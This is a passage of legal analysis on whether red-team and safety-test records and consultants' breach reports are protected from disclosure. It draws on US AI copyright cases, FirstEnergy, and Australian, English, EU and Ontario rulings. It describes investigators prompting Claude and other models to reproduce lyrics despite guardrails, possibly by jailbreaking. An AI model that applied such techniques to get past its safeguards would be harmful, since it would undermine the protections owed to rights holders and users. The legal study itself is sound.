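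The Legal Intelligencer published three articles on applying the ruling to data breaches. The February 9 article calls the ruling a roadmap for best practices, and the February 20 article applies it to outside vendors, including forensic and public relations firms. The March article argues that the ruling gives companies a strong answer to the decisions that refused to protect forensic reports. It also notes that plaintiffs will be able to reply that security staff usually discover a breach and start work on it before anyone calls a lawyer, and that the lawyers may have done little more than receive copies of the report.

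That article also says the court wrote that materials with business uses stay protected if they would not have existed in "substantially similar form" without the threat of litigation, but that sentence does not appear in the October opinion. The judges did not need to compare versions of a report, because the shareholders had conceded that there would have been no investigations at all without that threat. A developer therefore shouldn't cite *FirstEnergy* as a ruling on how different a lawyer's report must be from an ordinary one.

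Other commentary is more cautious. Baker Donelson, in *Cybersecurity Awareness Month 2025 How to Preserve Privilege in Cyber Investigations* (2025), sees the decision as contrary to the trend on forensic reports but notes that the case did not involve a data breach. Debevoise's *Sixth Circuit Finds Privilege Applicable to Internal Investigation* (2025) describes the law as still "in flux". Debevoise, which had directed Mandiant's work for Capital One, also published *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (May 2026), which warns that courts have "increasingly chipped away" at protection for forensic reports and does not mention *FirstEnergy*.

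The May guide cites *In re Samsung*, a 2024 ruling from New Jersey. Samsung claimed that the consultancy Stroz Friedberg had only interpreted technical matters for Samsung's outside lawyers. The court doubted this because Samsung had been heavily involved in Stroz's work and had circulated the analysis widely. A developer could expect the same response if its engineers helped a specialist design the tests and then shared the results widely.

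Neither the March article nor the May guide names a decision that has applied *FirstEnergy* to a technical consultant's report. The cautious reading fits the opinion better. A judge could follow *FirstEnergy* and still order a company to hand over a report like Capital One's, because a utility can keep the power on without a bribery investigation, but a hacked bank needs to know how the intruder got in.

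*FirstEnergy* probably weakens one argument against protecting a specialist's report. Judges have often treated engineers' or managers' use of a report as a sign that the company wanted it for business. The appeals court refused to infer an investigation's purpose from its later use, and federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee now have to follow that decision. Courts elsewhere may follow it but don't have to.

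Suppose Ohio's attorney general subpoenas the developer of the medicines chatbot, and the developer's law firm hires a specialist to help it decide whether the warnings shown to patients met the company's legal duties. The engineers later read the findings and rewrite the warnings. The developer could cite *FirstEnergy* to argue that this change is weak evidence of why the lawyers ordered the work. It could also cite *Genesco*, in which a trial judge in the same circuit protected a forensic firm's investigation. Its argument would be much weaker if the engineers had been waiting for the report from the beginning because nobody else was trying to find out what had gone wrong.

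## Tests of AI models run for lawyers in copyright suits

Authors, music publishers and film studios have sued AI companies for copying their work. People acting for these plaintiffs gathered evidence by typing prompts into the companies' models and keeping the replies that reproduced something the plaintiffs owned. The AI companies then demanded the full record, including the prompts that had produced nothing useful. Federal judges in California therefore had to decide who may see the results when somebody tests a model for a lawyer, a question that the judges in the breach cases and *FirstEnergy* did not have to consider.

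This testing closely resembles red teaming, but here the company that built the model wants the test records and its opponent is withholding them. The plaintiffs were also preparing or pursuing lawsuits, so they could claim work-product protection, and the limits in *Kovel* and *Ackert* hardly mattered.

### Why the failed attempts matter

Suppose a witness testifies that a specialist got the medicines chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose 10 times. The chatbot failed half the time if the specialist sent 20 prompts, but only once in every 2,000 tries if the specialist sent 20,000. A jury that hears only about the 10 failures can't tell how often the chatbot fails.

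The lower rate isn't necessarily reassuring. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 tries and answers 100,000 questions a day would give 50 dangerous answers daily if patients asked the kind of questions the specialist asked. If the specialist used elaborate tricks to get around the chatbot's safeguards, ordinary patients may almost never see a dangerous answer. If most of the 20,000 prompts were harmless variations on one another, the low failure rate means very little. An opponent therefore has reason to ask for the prompts as well as the total.

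### Tremblay v. OpenAI: prompts as a lawyer's thinking

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their complaint included some results from their tests of ChatGPT, and OpenAI asked for the rest, along with the settings of the accounts they had used. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) reports that Magistrate Judge Robert Illman granted the request on June 24, 2024. He treated the settings and the negative results as factual work product and held that the authors had waived protection for them.

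District Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin overruled Illman on August 8. Illman's view has some appeal, because a log of prompts and replies looks like a set of facts. But according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024), she wrote that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained counsel's opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT, which made them opinion work product. Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) adds that she also treated the account settings and negative test results as opinion work product.

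Her reasoning resembles what the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* about a lawyer's interview notes. A lawyer's choice of questions shows what the lawyer thinks is important. A failed prompt may show even more than a successful one, because it can reveal a theory that the lawyer tried and dropped.

The category mattered because opinion work product is, in the judge's phrase, "virtually undiscoverable". Bloomberg Law reports that she would not extend the waiver beyond the complaint because OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for the material. As a result, McGuireWoods explains, the authors had given up protection for the prompts that supported their claim, but not for the ones they had left out.

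A developer could cite *Tremblay* to withhold red-team prompts that its lawyers wrote in anticipation of a lawsuit. The decision is less helpful if a specialist wrote the prompts, because the judge relied on the fact that lawyers had written the prompts in that case. The developer would then have to argue that the specialist is one of the other representatives whose opinions Rule 26 protects. DLA Piper's method falls between the two. Its lawyers write the first prompts, but an AI tool then generates thousands of variations, and it is hard to argue that the tool's wording reflects a lawyer's opinion.

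### Concord v. Anthropic: from examples to evidence

Music publishers led by Concord Music Group accuse Anthropic of training its chatbot Claude on their song lyrics and of letting Claude reproduce them. The publishers prompted Claude before they sued in October 2023, and their investigators and some of their witnesses did so again afterwards. They gave Anthropic the nearly 5,000 prompts and replies they relied on, but Anthropic also wanted all the others, along with the settings.

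Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to compel disclosure in her May 23, 2025 *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*. She agreed with *Tremblay* that failed prompts and the related settings were work product. She found it harder to decide how much protection the publishers had waived by using their tests in the complaint and in requests for a preliminary injunction. Under Ninth Circuit law, a party can't use some protected material to support its case while withholding the rest, but a court may order only the disclosure needed to remove the unfair advantage.

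Anthropic argued that the publishers could not say Claude made infringement easy if their successes had required hundreds of failed attempts. Van Keulen answered that the publishers had so far cited their prompts only as examples of infringement, and that it was too early to know how they would prove ease of use. This distinction is sound, because one reproduced lyric is enough to show that Claude can reproduce lyrics, but the failed attempts also matter in judging how easily it does so. Van Keulen left Anthropic free to make narrower requests later.

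In the same order, she told Anthropic to give the publishers a random sample of 5 million prompts to Claude with their replies, half from before the lawsuit and half from after. The two sides had agreed to assume a prevalence of 0.00006, or about 300 relevant records in the sample. If the publishers' investigators had produced many of those, the sample would exaggerate how often ordinary users got lyrics.

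#### The October and November rulings: counts without prompts

By October 2025 the publishers had a more specific plan. They wanted to show that the guardrails meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics did not work well. Part of their evidence would be that their investigators had still obtained lyrics after Anthropic had apparently installed the guardrails.

That changed what fairness required. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes van Keulen's finding of a "limited and narrow waiver". If the publishers were going to show how many times the guardrails had failed, Anthropic had to be able to show how many times they had not. Van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose overall figures from their investigation. They also had to count their own records in the 5-million sample and say how many had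 produced lyrics and how many had not, whether because they triggered a guardrail or for another reason.

Van Keulen did not give Anthropic the prompts or let it question a representative of the publishers about the investigation. She also refused to give it the usernames and email addresses that the investigators had used. Anthropic kept logs of conversations with Claude, so it probably already had many of the prompts and only needed a way to identify them. She feared that the usernames would give it "the key it needs to unlock the door". Anthropic asked District Judge Eumi Lee to reverse the parts of the order that went against it.

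Anthropic then asked for the same three counts for another set of about 15,000 records, which it had found by searching for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the lawsuit. The publishers objected that the records were not a random sample, so the counts could mislead. They also worried that Anthropic could work backwards from such a small set to identify their undisclosed prompts. Van Keulen ordered the publishers to provide the counts but barred Anthropic from asking about them in depositions, according to *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits.

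#### The December ruling: the post-suit record opens

Anthropic asked for the prompts again. On December 4, van Keulen (2025) called for the complete deposition transcripts of three witnesses before a December 16 hearing, in *Order re Discovery Disputes*. *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data* (Atkins, 2025) reports that at the hearing, the publishers called Anthropic's request a third attempt to break through their work-product protection.

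Two days later, van Keulen granted part of it. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* gives a detailed account of her order, which separated the prompts by who had used them and when:

| Tests of Claude | What Anthropic could get |
|---|---|
| After the suit, by investigators and client witnesses | Every prompt and reply, including failures |
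| After the suit, with prompts that lawyers wrote and gave to those people | The same |
| After the suit, with lawyers' prompts that no investigator or client witness used | No prompts |
| Before the suit, apart from records the publishers had relied on | Counts of successes and failures |
| The publishers' own records in the 5-million sample | More detailed counts than in October |

The post-suit record became open to Anthropic because the publishers planned to have their investigator and client witnesses tell the jury that they had got lyrics out of Claude despite the guardrails, using prompts that "anyone could do". Anthropic could not test that claim without comparing the successful prompts with the unsuccessful ones. It would want to know whether the investigators had resorted to jailbreaking (using tricks to get around a model's safeguards) and whether an ordinary user would ever type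 such prompts, and a count could not show either.

The publishers said they would use the pre-suit tests mainly to show that Claude was easy to use for infringement and that Anthropic had infringed willfully. Van Keulen thought the wording of failed prompts mattered much less to those points, and that the ratio of successes to failures would be enough for cross-examination. This part of the ruling is less convincing. How easy it is to infringe with Claude depends partly on what a person has to type, and a high success rate with very contrived prompts would not show that infringement was easy.

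She was firmer about the counts, writing that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". The two sides disagreed about how to count replies in which Claude had supposedly made up lyrics, but she did not accept this as a reason to withhold figures. She ordered separate totals for successes, disputed results, guardrail refusals and other harmless replies, though she admitted that sorting them would be somewhat subjective.

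The ruling on prompts that lawyers wrote and handed over matters most for outside specialists. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* quotes the order as covering prompts "originally drafted by attorneys and then given to investigators". *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) reports that van Keulen still regarded such prompts as opinion work product. The publishers lost that protection by planning to use the tests in evidence, even though lawyers had written the prompts.

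Lawyers could get around this rule by trying 20,000 prompts in private, finding 10 that work, and giving only those to an investigator. The investigator's complete record would then show 10 successes in 10 tries. Anthropic would learn the actual success rate only if the counts included the lawyers' own attempts.

### Disney v. Midjourney: unused prompts on a public service

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator, for copying their characters. The studios agreed to disclose the prompts behind the images in their complaints, and the other images those prompts had produced at the same time. Midjourney also wanted the prompts and images that the studios had created for the complaints but not used. Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin refused to make the studios disclose these on June 15, 2026, according to Tushnet's *Midjourney can't force Disney to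 disclose the prompts it used*.

Midjourney argued that the studios had waived protection as soon as they submitted their prompts, an argument that was not central in the other two cases. It pointed to its terms of service, which make prompts and images public by default and give the company a broad license to reproduce and distribute what users type. Midjourney was also the studios' opponent, and a party normally loses work-product protection by showing material to its adversary.

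Richlin rejected the argument because waiving work product protection requires an act inconsistent with the adversary system, not just revealing something confidential, and investigating before filing a lawsuit is an ordinary part of that system. The result is sensible, since nobody can test Midjourney without typing prompts into it. If doing so waived protection, an AI company could write terms that gave it access to every opponent's investigation. Tushnet notes that Midjourney can still look for the studios' prompts itself.

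Under the ruling, a developer that expects a lawsuit may keep work-product protection when its specialist tests a product through another company's servers, despite that company's terms. Those terms could still destroy attorney-client privilege, as they helped to do in *Heppner*, so the ruling is less useful for tests before release.

District Judge John Kronstadt may overturn parts of Richlin's order. Midjourney asked him to, and he heard arguments on August 17, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026). The questions the article reports were about another part of the dispute, the studios' development of their own AI tools.

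### Does the protection hide the denominator?

Tushnet, a law professor who writes about copyright, objects that the order makes some relevant facts unavailable. If it matters how hard someone had to work to make a model infringe, the unused prompts are some of the best evidence. To her, the ruling seems to stop Midjourney from using such evidence to defend its copying as fair use, which she calls "directionally wrong", though she says she is no expert on evidence. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Disney disclosed how many prompts it had needed, the kind of figure van Keulen had ordered disclosed in *Concord*.

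Richlin's first answer was that the unused prompts were "infinitesimal" compared with the tens of millions of subscribers' prompts involving the studios' characters. The parties were finalizing a way to sample those, so the missing prompts would not distort the damages. That is a good reply about how much infringement took place, but a weaker one if a studio's witness tells a jury how easily Midjourney produced a particular character, because the witness would be describing the studio's own attempts.

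His second answer was that lawyers choose which facts and arguments to include in every court filing, and if that choice waived protection for everything they left out, very little would remain protected. This argument is persuasive for a complaint, which only has to set out a claim. Van Keulen had reached a similar result in May 2025, when the publishers had used their tests only as examples. She went further in December because the publishers were going to offer the tests as proof of how well the guardrails worked. If the studios' witnesses testified about their tests for the same purpose, Midjourney could repeat its request and cite *Concord*, although Richlin would not have to follow it.

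To reduce the conflict, Tushnet suggests that if an AI company offers evidence that it tried to make infringing replies hard to get, the plaintiff should have to do more to show that those efforts failed. The plaintiff could use users' records or run new tests that it is willing to disclose in full, and its lawyers' earlier attempts could stay private.

Van Keulen's counts are the more practical compromise. They reveal almost nothing about a lawyer's strategy, but they let a jury distinguish 10 successes in 20 tries from 10 in 20,000. They don't show whether the prompts resembled normal use, and the publishers fairly objected that figures from a set chosen by keyword can mislead. Even so, a party that quotes its successes seems to have little good reason to withhold the number of attempts.

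### How far the rulings reach a developer's own tests

These three disputes were about the plaintiffs' tests. None of the judges decided whether a developer may withhold its own red-team results or safety evaluations, so a developer would have to argue from these rulings by analogy.

The analogy is weakest for tests run before a model's release. The authors, publishers and studios ran their tests only to prepare or pursue a lawsuit. A developer testing a model before release usually has other reasons and expects no particular lawsuit, so it would struggle to claim work-product protection at all. Its position is much closer to the plaintiffs' when a family has threatened to sue over a model's answer and the developer's lawyers have a specialist reproduce that answer.

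The defendants in the copyright suits also had more access to evidence than a patient suing the developer of a chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney could test their own models as much as they liked, and Anthropic had enough logs to supply millions of records, so they lost little by not seeing the plaintiffs' failed prompts. The patient has only their own logs, and so has a better argument for needing the specialist's factual records.

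The patient could ask for something like the 5-million sample instead. Van Keulen's order shows that a court may make a developer hand over a large random sample of real conversations, subject to confidentiality rules, whether or not the developer must disclose its lawyers' tests. Such a sample would help the patient show how often a fairly common failure occurs. But if the chatbot gives a lethal answer once in a million conversations, a sample of 5 million would contain only about five such answers. An unreleased model has no conversations with the public to sample.

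A developer would also be tempted to select different results than a plaintiff would. Suppose it runs one test of 20,000 ordinary questions and another of 20 questions from patients in distress, and the chatbot gives 10 dangerous answers in each. The developer would want to tell the jury about only the first test. Under the reasoning in *Concord*, a developer that offers its testing as proof that the chatbot is safe should expect to hand over at least the counts from both tests, and probably the prompts too if a witness calls the testing realistic or thorough.

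The litigation lawyers Cox and Dabdoub think this will happen well beyond copyright. They were writing in sponsored content for clients, but the prediction is reasonable because the waiver rule van Keulen applied isn't specific to copyright. They advise companies to decide at the start whether they will ever use a test as evidence. If so, they say, the company should control who runs the prompts, keep the unsuccessful ones, and be able to show that the record is complete.

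A specialist who testifies as an expert may also have to disclose the prompts used to test a model. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes a May 2026 order that required a plaintiff to produce the prompts its expert had used to analyze documents with AI. The plaintiff objected, arguing in part that the prompts did not exist, and the district court suspended the order while it considered the objection. The dispute is only a rough guide because that expert was using AI as a tool rather than testing it. But a safety specialist's prompts are much closer to the core of the specialist's opinion, so an opponent would have a stronger reason to ask for them.

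A developer may lose protection even if it never mentions its tests. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that a court found OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege by continuing to deny that it had infringed willfully. OpenAI said it would not rely on any particular communication with its lawyers. The court considered this irrelevant because OpenAI had put its good faith and state of mind in dispute and could not block every inquiry into them.

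That ruling concerned lawyers' communications, not safety tests. But families who sue over a chatbot may well claim that the developer knew it was dangerous and released it anyway. If other courts took the same approach, a developer that argued it had acted in good faith could have to reveal what its lawyers' specialist had told it. The developer would run less of that risk if it denied that the chatbot caused the harm and said nothing about what it had believed.

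## Medibank, Optus and the rules outside the United States

A developer that sells a chatbot abroad may have to defend the secrecy of its test reports under rules very different from American ones. The most useful foreign decisions come from Australia, where the health insurer Medibank and the telephone company Optus both lost disputes over consultants' reports on data breaches. Medibank successfully withheld several other reports in the same case, which makes it easier to see what mattered to the judge.

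### Australia's dominant-purpose test

In Australia, legal professional privilege covers both legal advice and preparation for litigation. To claim it, a company must prove that the dominant purpose of a document was to get legal advice, or legal help with actual or expected proceedings. The High Court, the country's highest court, adopted this test in a 1999 tax case, *Esso Australia Resources v Commissioner of Taxation*, and rejected tests based on a sole or a substantial purpose. "Dominant" means the "ruling, prevailing or most influential purpose". Judges decide this objectively, so an honest belief by the company's officers that the legal purpose came first isn't enough.

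The Australian test resembles the American primary-purpose test but is stricter than *Kellogg*, which requires only a significant legal purpose. It is also stricter than the work-product test that Experian passed, which did not require litigation to be the company's main motive. But an Australian judge weighs a document's purposes against one another and need not ask, as the court did when Capital One lost, whether the company would have commissioned much the same document without a lawsuit.

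If a company has a hiring tool tested as much for legal advice as for a product decision, it might keep the results privileged in Washington, D.C., but not in Australia, because neither purpose is dominant.

### Which Medibank reports stayed secret

Between August and October 2022, criminals used stolen credentials to enter Medibank's systems and copy customers' data. They threatened executives with a list of customers' health treatments, including treatment for drug abuse, and demanded a ransom, which Medibank refused to pay. Customers brought a class action and asked for seven consultants' reports and a set of emails.

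Rofe (2025), in *McClure v Medibank Private Limited*, ruled on each document separately. King & Wood Mallesons, Medibank's outside law firm, had a part in all of them:

| Documents | How the law firm was involved | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports by the security company CrowdStrike | Medibank hired CrowdStrike on October 12; the law firm hired it directly on November 18 and then requested each report | Privileged |
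| Two reports by Threat Intelligence, which already had a contract to respond to Medibank's security incidents | The law firm hired it separately on December 22 | Privileged |
| Emails and attachments from CyberCX and Coveware, two firms that helped with the ransom demand | CyberCX sent them to a partner at the law firm | Privileged |
| Three reports by the consultancy Deloitte | The law firm signed the engagement letter after Medibank's managers had recommended Deloitte | Not privileged |

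Rofe chose not to read the reports and looked instead at what had led to each one. The engagement letters had instructions for the consultants to write that their work was for the dominant purpose of legal advice, so she expected the reports to be "peppered" with such phrases, which she thought largely meaningless on their own. CrowdStrike's first contract with Medibank also called for American labels such as "attorney work product".

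A partner at the law firm had asked CrowdStrike to explain which systems the intruder had entered and when, using data it had collected while responding to the attack. He later asked for more detail about one set of software products. Rofe accepted that the firm needed the answers to advise Medibank, although much of CrowdStrike's other work may have been operational. She protected only the reports, not the earlier information they drew on.

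The Threat Intelligence ruling is more surprising after *Capital One*, where a law firm had also hired a consultant already under contract for incident response. Medibank's customers objected that the "cyber security expert assistance" the law firm wanted was exactly what Threat Intelligence already provided. But Medibank had given the customers two earlier reports that Threat Intelligence had written for the business. The law firm also had a new reason to hire Threat Intelligence, because the national privacy regulator had opened an investigation on December 1 and the firm needed technical help to respond.

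The customers also helped Medibank's claim by not asking to cross-examine the partner who explained why the firm had wanted these reports. Rofe found no evidence that contradicted him. An opponent who questions the lawyer closely, before a judge who reads the reports, might do better.

Rofe did not require the consultants to interpret what the client had told its lawyers, a condition that causes trouble under *Kovel* and *Ackert*. An AI developer's lawyers in Australia could therefore ask a specialist to find out why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer and have a good claim to privilege over the report, even if it contained facts that nobody at the company knew. The developer would still have to show that legal advice was the dominant reason for the request.

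### Why Medibank had to hand over Deloitte's reports

The Deloitte engagement appeared to have at least as strong a claim to privilege. The law firm's letter of November 15, 2022, referred to expected class actions and investigations and said that Deloitte's dominant purpose was to help the firm give legal advice. Medibank's chair, chief executive, general counsel and outside lawyer all gave evidence to the same effect. Rofe accepted that they held these views and that the legal purpose was real, but found that other purposes were at least as important.

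Medibank had announced the review to the stock exchange on November 7, before it chose Deloitte. It said the purpose was "to ensure that we learn from this event" and to strengthen its protection of customers, and it promised to share the key outcomes "where appropriate". The chair and the chief executive repeated this explanation at the annual meeting. Later that day the chief executive emailed it to about 3,750 employees, and in December Medibank published a letter to customers in newspapers around the country. Medibank did not mention legal advice in any of these statements.

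The chief executive, David Koczkar, testified that he had left out the legal purpose because mentioning it would only have made investors worried and suspicious. That is believable, but it doesn't explain why Medibank publicized a confidential legal review at all. Rofe contrasted this publicity with Medibank's treatment of CrowdStrike and Threat Intelligence, which it never named in its public statements.

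The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises insurers, was also closely involved. It was likely to conduct its own review unless Medibank's review met its needs. Koczkar thought it would be "expedient" for one review to serve both Medibank and APRA, so Medibank consulted APRA about the choice of Deloitte and the scope of the work. After a meeting with APRA, the single review became three, covering the incident, its root cause, and Medibank's compliance with APRA's information security standard. APRA staff met Medibank and Deloitte together five times during the work, and APRA received all three reports.

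Medibank and APRA did not agree on terms to preserve privilege until February 2023. Rofe held that this agreement could not retroactively create a dominant legal purpose.

Deloitte also reported directly to the board, which wanted what the chair called an "unvarnished" view of what had happened. The chair met Deloitte's people before board meetings without lawyers present, and many managers who were not lawyers attended Deloitte's presentations.

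Medibank's best argument was that its lawyers needed someone to explain raw technical data in plain English. Rofe answered that CrowdStrike and Threat Intelligence could already do this, and that Koczkar had testified that the internal investigation gave him a reasonable understanding of events. Rofe also answered that Deloitte's reports did much more than explain the data. Rofe distinguished the legal purpose, which was to work out Medibank's liability for past events, from the stated public purpose of improving security in the future.

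The distinction between past and future is useful but can't decide every case, because a lawyer who advises on whether a company is still breaking the law has to know whether its repairs work. Still, a specialist's recommendations for retraining a developer's chatbot are likely to count against a claim to privilege in Australia, as they probably would in the United States.

### The appeal

On March 20, 2026, the Full Federal Court, a panel of three judges, refused Medibank permission to appeal. Wigney, Lee and Hespe (2026), in *Medibank Private Limited v McClure*, found no arguable error in Rofe's main conclusion. Lee, who wrote the main judgment, said that hiring an expert through lawyers may be a strong sign of a legal purpose, but that a lawyer's engagement letter has no "talismanic significance". If the letter's wording could settle whether privilege applies, privilege would depend on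 drafting rather than substance.

He softened Rofe's view that the close involvement of the regulator, APRA, was "antithetical" to maintaining the privilege. He thought a legal purpose and a regulatory one could coexist. Medibank's difficulty was that APRA had helped shape the review from the start, and that one of the reports was specifically about APRA's own standard.

An AI company that tells a regulator about a legal review already under way would be in a better position than Medibank was. Rofe discussed an earlier case, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Macleod* (2024), in which the food company Noumi had given a PwC report to the corporate regulator under a written agreement. The Full Federal Court overturned a finding that this had waived privilege. Many American courts would treat such a disclosure as a waiver whatever the agreement's terms.

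In April 2023 Medibank told the stock exchange that Deloitte had made recommendations and that it would carry out all of them. Rofe held, as an alternative ground, that this waived any privilege in the recommendations. Lee disagreed with Rofe on this point too, because Medibank had revealed neither the content of the recommendations nor the reasoning behind them. His view did not affect the result, since the reports were not privileged anyway.

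Publishing a favorable finding is riskier. TerraCom, another Australian company, announced that an independent investigation by PwC had cleared its chief executive and chief financial officer of wrongdoing. The courts held that TerraCom could not use that conclusion to deflect criticism and still withhold the report. In Australia, a developer could therefore probably announce that it was acting on a specialist's advice, but it could lose privilege by announcing that the specialist had found its chatbot safe. The Sixth Circuit was more lenient in *FirstEnergy*, where revealing bare conclusions did not waive privilege.

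Medibank confirms in a company announcement, *2022 cybercrime event*, that the court ordered it to give the Deloitte reports to the customers' lawyers under an agreed confidentiality regime. The month after Rofe's ruling, the Federal Court of Australia (2025) dismissed the part of the customers' application that sought the other documents.

### Optus: announce first, hire the lawyers' expert later

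Optus had lost a similar dispute two years earlier. In September 2022 an attacker obtained private information about up to 9.5 million of its customers. Its general counsel, Nicholas Kusalic, immediately expected lawsuits and retained the law firm Ashurst the day after he learned of the attack. He wanted Ashurst to commission a confidential forensic investigation.

But Optus had already told the public about the investigation by the time Ashurst commissioned it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Singtel Optus Pty Ltd v Robertson* (2024) sets out the order of events:

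- On October 3, Optus announced that it was appointing Deloitte to conduct an "independent external review" of the attack and of its security.
- On October 11, the board approved the appointment in a resolution that did not mention legal advice.
- On October 21, Ashurst formally engaged Deloitte, and four days later it sent Deloitte a protocol on privilege.

Beach (2023), in *Robertson v Singtel Optus Pty Ltd*, rejected Optus's claim to privilege. He accepted that Optus wanted Deloitte's report partly for legal advice, but found that the company had not proved this was the dominant purpose. Optus relied on a sworn statement by Kusalic, whom the customers' lawyers did not cross-examine. It called no evidence from its chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, who was quoted in the announcement. According to Optus's grounds of appeal, Beach treated the announcement as the "best evidence" of her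 purpose and held her absence against the company.

The Full Federal Court refused permission to appeal in May 2024. *Report created for multiple purposes* (2024), an article in the lawyers' magazine QLS Proctor, quotes the judges as agreeing that Optus had several purposes and had not shown which was dominant. Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that had lodged a complaint against Optus on behalf of customers, explains that Kusalic's evidence showed his own purpose but not necessarily the company's. The firm had an interest in the outcome, but its account fits the judgment. A general counsel usually can't give evidence of the purposes of everyone who wanted a report.

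Optus also argued that Beach should have judged its purpose as of the date Ashurst hired Deloitte, or the date Deloitte delivered the report. The appeal judges, quoted by the Australian law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024), answered that the relevant time will usually be when the company commissions the report, although later events can also be evidence. A developer that announces an independent safety review of its chatbot a few days before its law firm signs the contract should expect a judge to look closely at the announcement.

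### England: an outside expert usually needs a lawsuit in view

English law offers less protection than Australian law for tests that a company commissions before any dispute. Its legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. Litigation privilege also covers their exchanges with outsiders, including experts, but only if adversarial proceedings are under way or reasonably contemplated and the exchange is mainly for use in them.

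The Court of Appeal's 2003 decision in *Three Rivers (No 5)* shows how narrowly English judges read legal advice privilege. After the bank BCCI collapsed, the Bank of England set up a small unit to deal with its lawyers during an official inquiry. Creditors later sued the Bank and asked for documents that other employees had prepared. The court held that only the unit was the lawyers' client, so the other employees' documents were not privileged, even those meant for the lawyers. According to Mondaq's *The Director Of The Serious Fraud Office v Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation*, the client means only those people in a company whom it has authorized to seek and receive legal advice.

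In England, the privilege may not cover what an engineer writes to the company's lawyers about a chatbot's failures, although *Upjohn* rejected a similar limit in the United States. An outside specialist is even less likely to count as the client, and England has no equivalent of a Kovel arrangement to extend the privilege to the specialist.

The Court of Appeal took a broader view of litigation privilege in *SFO v ENRC* (2018). Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation (ENRC), a mining company, began an internal investigation in 2011 after a whistleblower alleged corruption there. According to 5SAH's *SFO v ENRC*, a barristers' factsheet, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and corruption, opened a criminal investigation in April 2013 and demanded documents created by ENRC's lawyers and accountants. The High Court, an English trial court, largely sided with the SFO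 in 2017. JD Supra's *Court of Appeal Decision in SFO v ENRC* reports that the High Court required a real likelihood of litigation and did not consider a criminal investigation adversarial enough.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. Freshfields' *ENRC appeal on privilege* explains that the judges thought ENRC reasonably contemplated criminal proceedings when it began its investigation, before the SFO had contacted it. They accepted that a large company often has to investigate before it knows whether anyone did wrong. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *ENRC wins privilege appeal against the SFO*, they held that this uncertainty does not in itself prevent a company from reasonably contemplating a prosecution.

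According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Serious Fraud Office (SFO) v Eurasian Natural Resources Corp Ltd (ENRC)* (2018), the court held that privilege covered both the lawyers' interviews and the review of ENRC's books and records, because their dominant purpose was to resist or avoid prosecution. ENRC had repeatedly assured the SFO that it would share its findings, but it never did. Medibank's promises to share its findings counted against its privilege claim, but Medibank had also let its regulator help shape the review and then delivered the reports.

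*ENRC* would help a developer that hired a specialist mainly to defend itself against a prosecution or lawsuit it reasonably expected, for example after an employee reported that its chatbot was giving patients dangerous advice. The decision does little to protect an ordinary compliance review. If a law firm retains a specialist to check whether a new hiring tool discriminates, and nobody has complained, the specialist's report to the firm is generally not privileged. The firm's own advice to the company is privileged, so in a later lawsuit the company could withhold that advice but have to disclose the test results on which it was based.

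### The European Commission: only independent lawyers

In European Commission investigations, privilege covers written communications with an independent lawyer qualified in a member state, if they were made for the client's rights of defense. The EU's Court of Justice set out this rule in *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982) and refused to extend it to in-house lawyers in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010). In *Akzo*, Commission officials had copied emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The court held that bar membership did not make the lawyer independent, because he was still the company's employee.

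Under this rule, the Commission may be able to read emails about a red-team report from an American developer's general counsel, even if they are privileged in the United States. It may also be able to read advice from a law firm whose lawyers are qualified only in the United States.

Neither judgment concerned a technical expert. At an earlier stage of *Akzo*, in 2007, the lower EU court accepted that a company's preparatory documents could be privileged, but only if the company had drawn them up exclusively to seek advice from an outside lawyer in exercising its rights of defense. This is stricter than a dominant-purpose test, and a specialist's report that engineers also planned to use would probably not meet it.

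Both cases arose under competition law, so they do not by themselves settle what a developer may withhold when the Commission enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A cautious developer would still plan on the same limits.

### Ontario: facts a company has to report

In Ontario, a company's legal duty to report can limit what it keeps secret. A 2019 cyberattack on LifeLabs, a medical laboratory company, exposed the health information of millions of Canadians. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia investigated jointly. LifeLabs claimed privilege over material that included a security consultant's report, and tried to stop the commissioners from publishing facts that it said came from privileged documents.

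In 2024, Ontario's Divisional Court ruled that LifeLabs could not avoid its duties under health privacy law by putting the facts about a breach into documents prepared for its lawyers. The law required the company to investigate the breach, contain it and answer the commissioners' questions. The ruling resembles the distinction between facts and communications in *Upjohn*, but the limit on privilege is stronger here because a company that has to find out what happened can't easily reply that only its lawyers' consultant knows.

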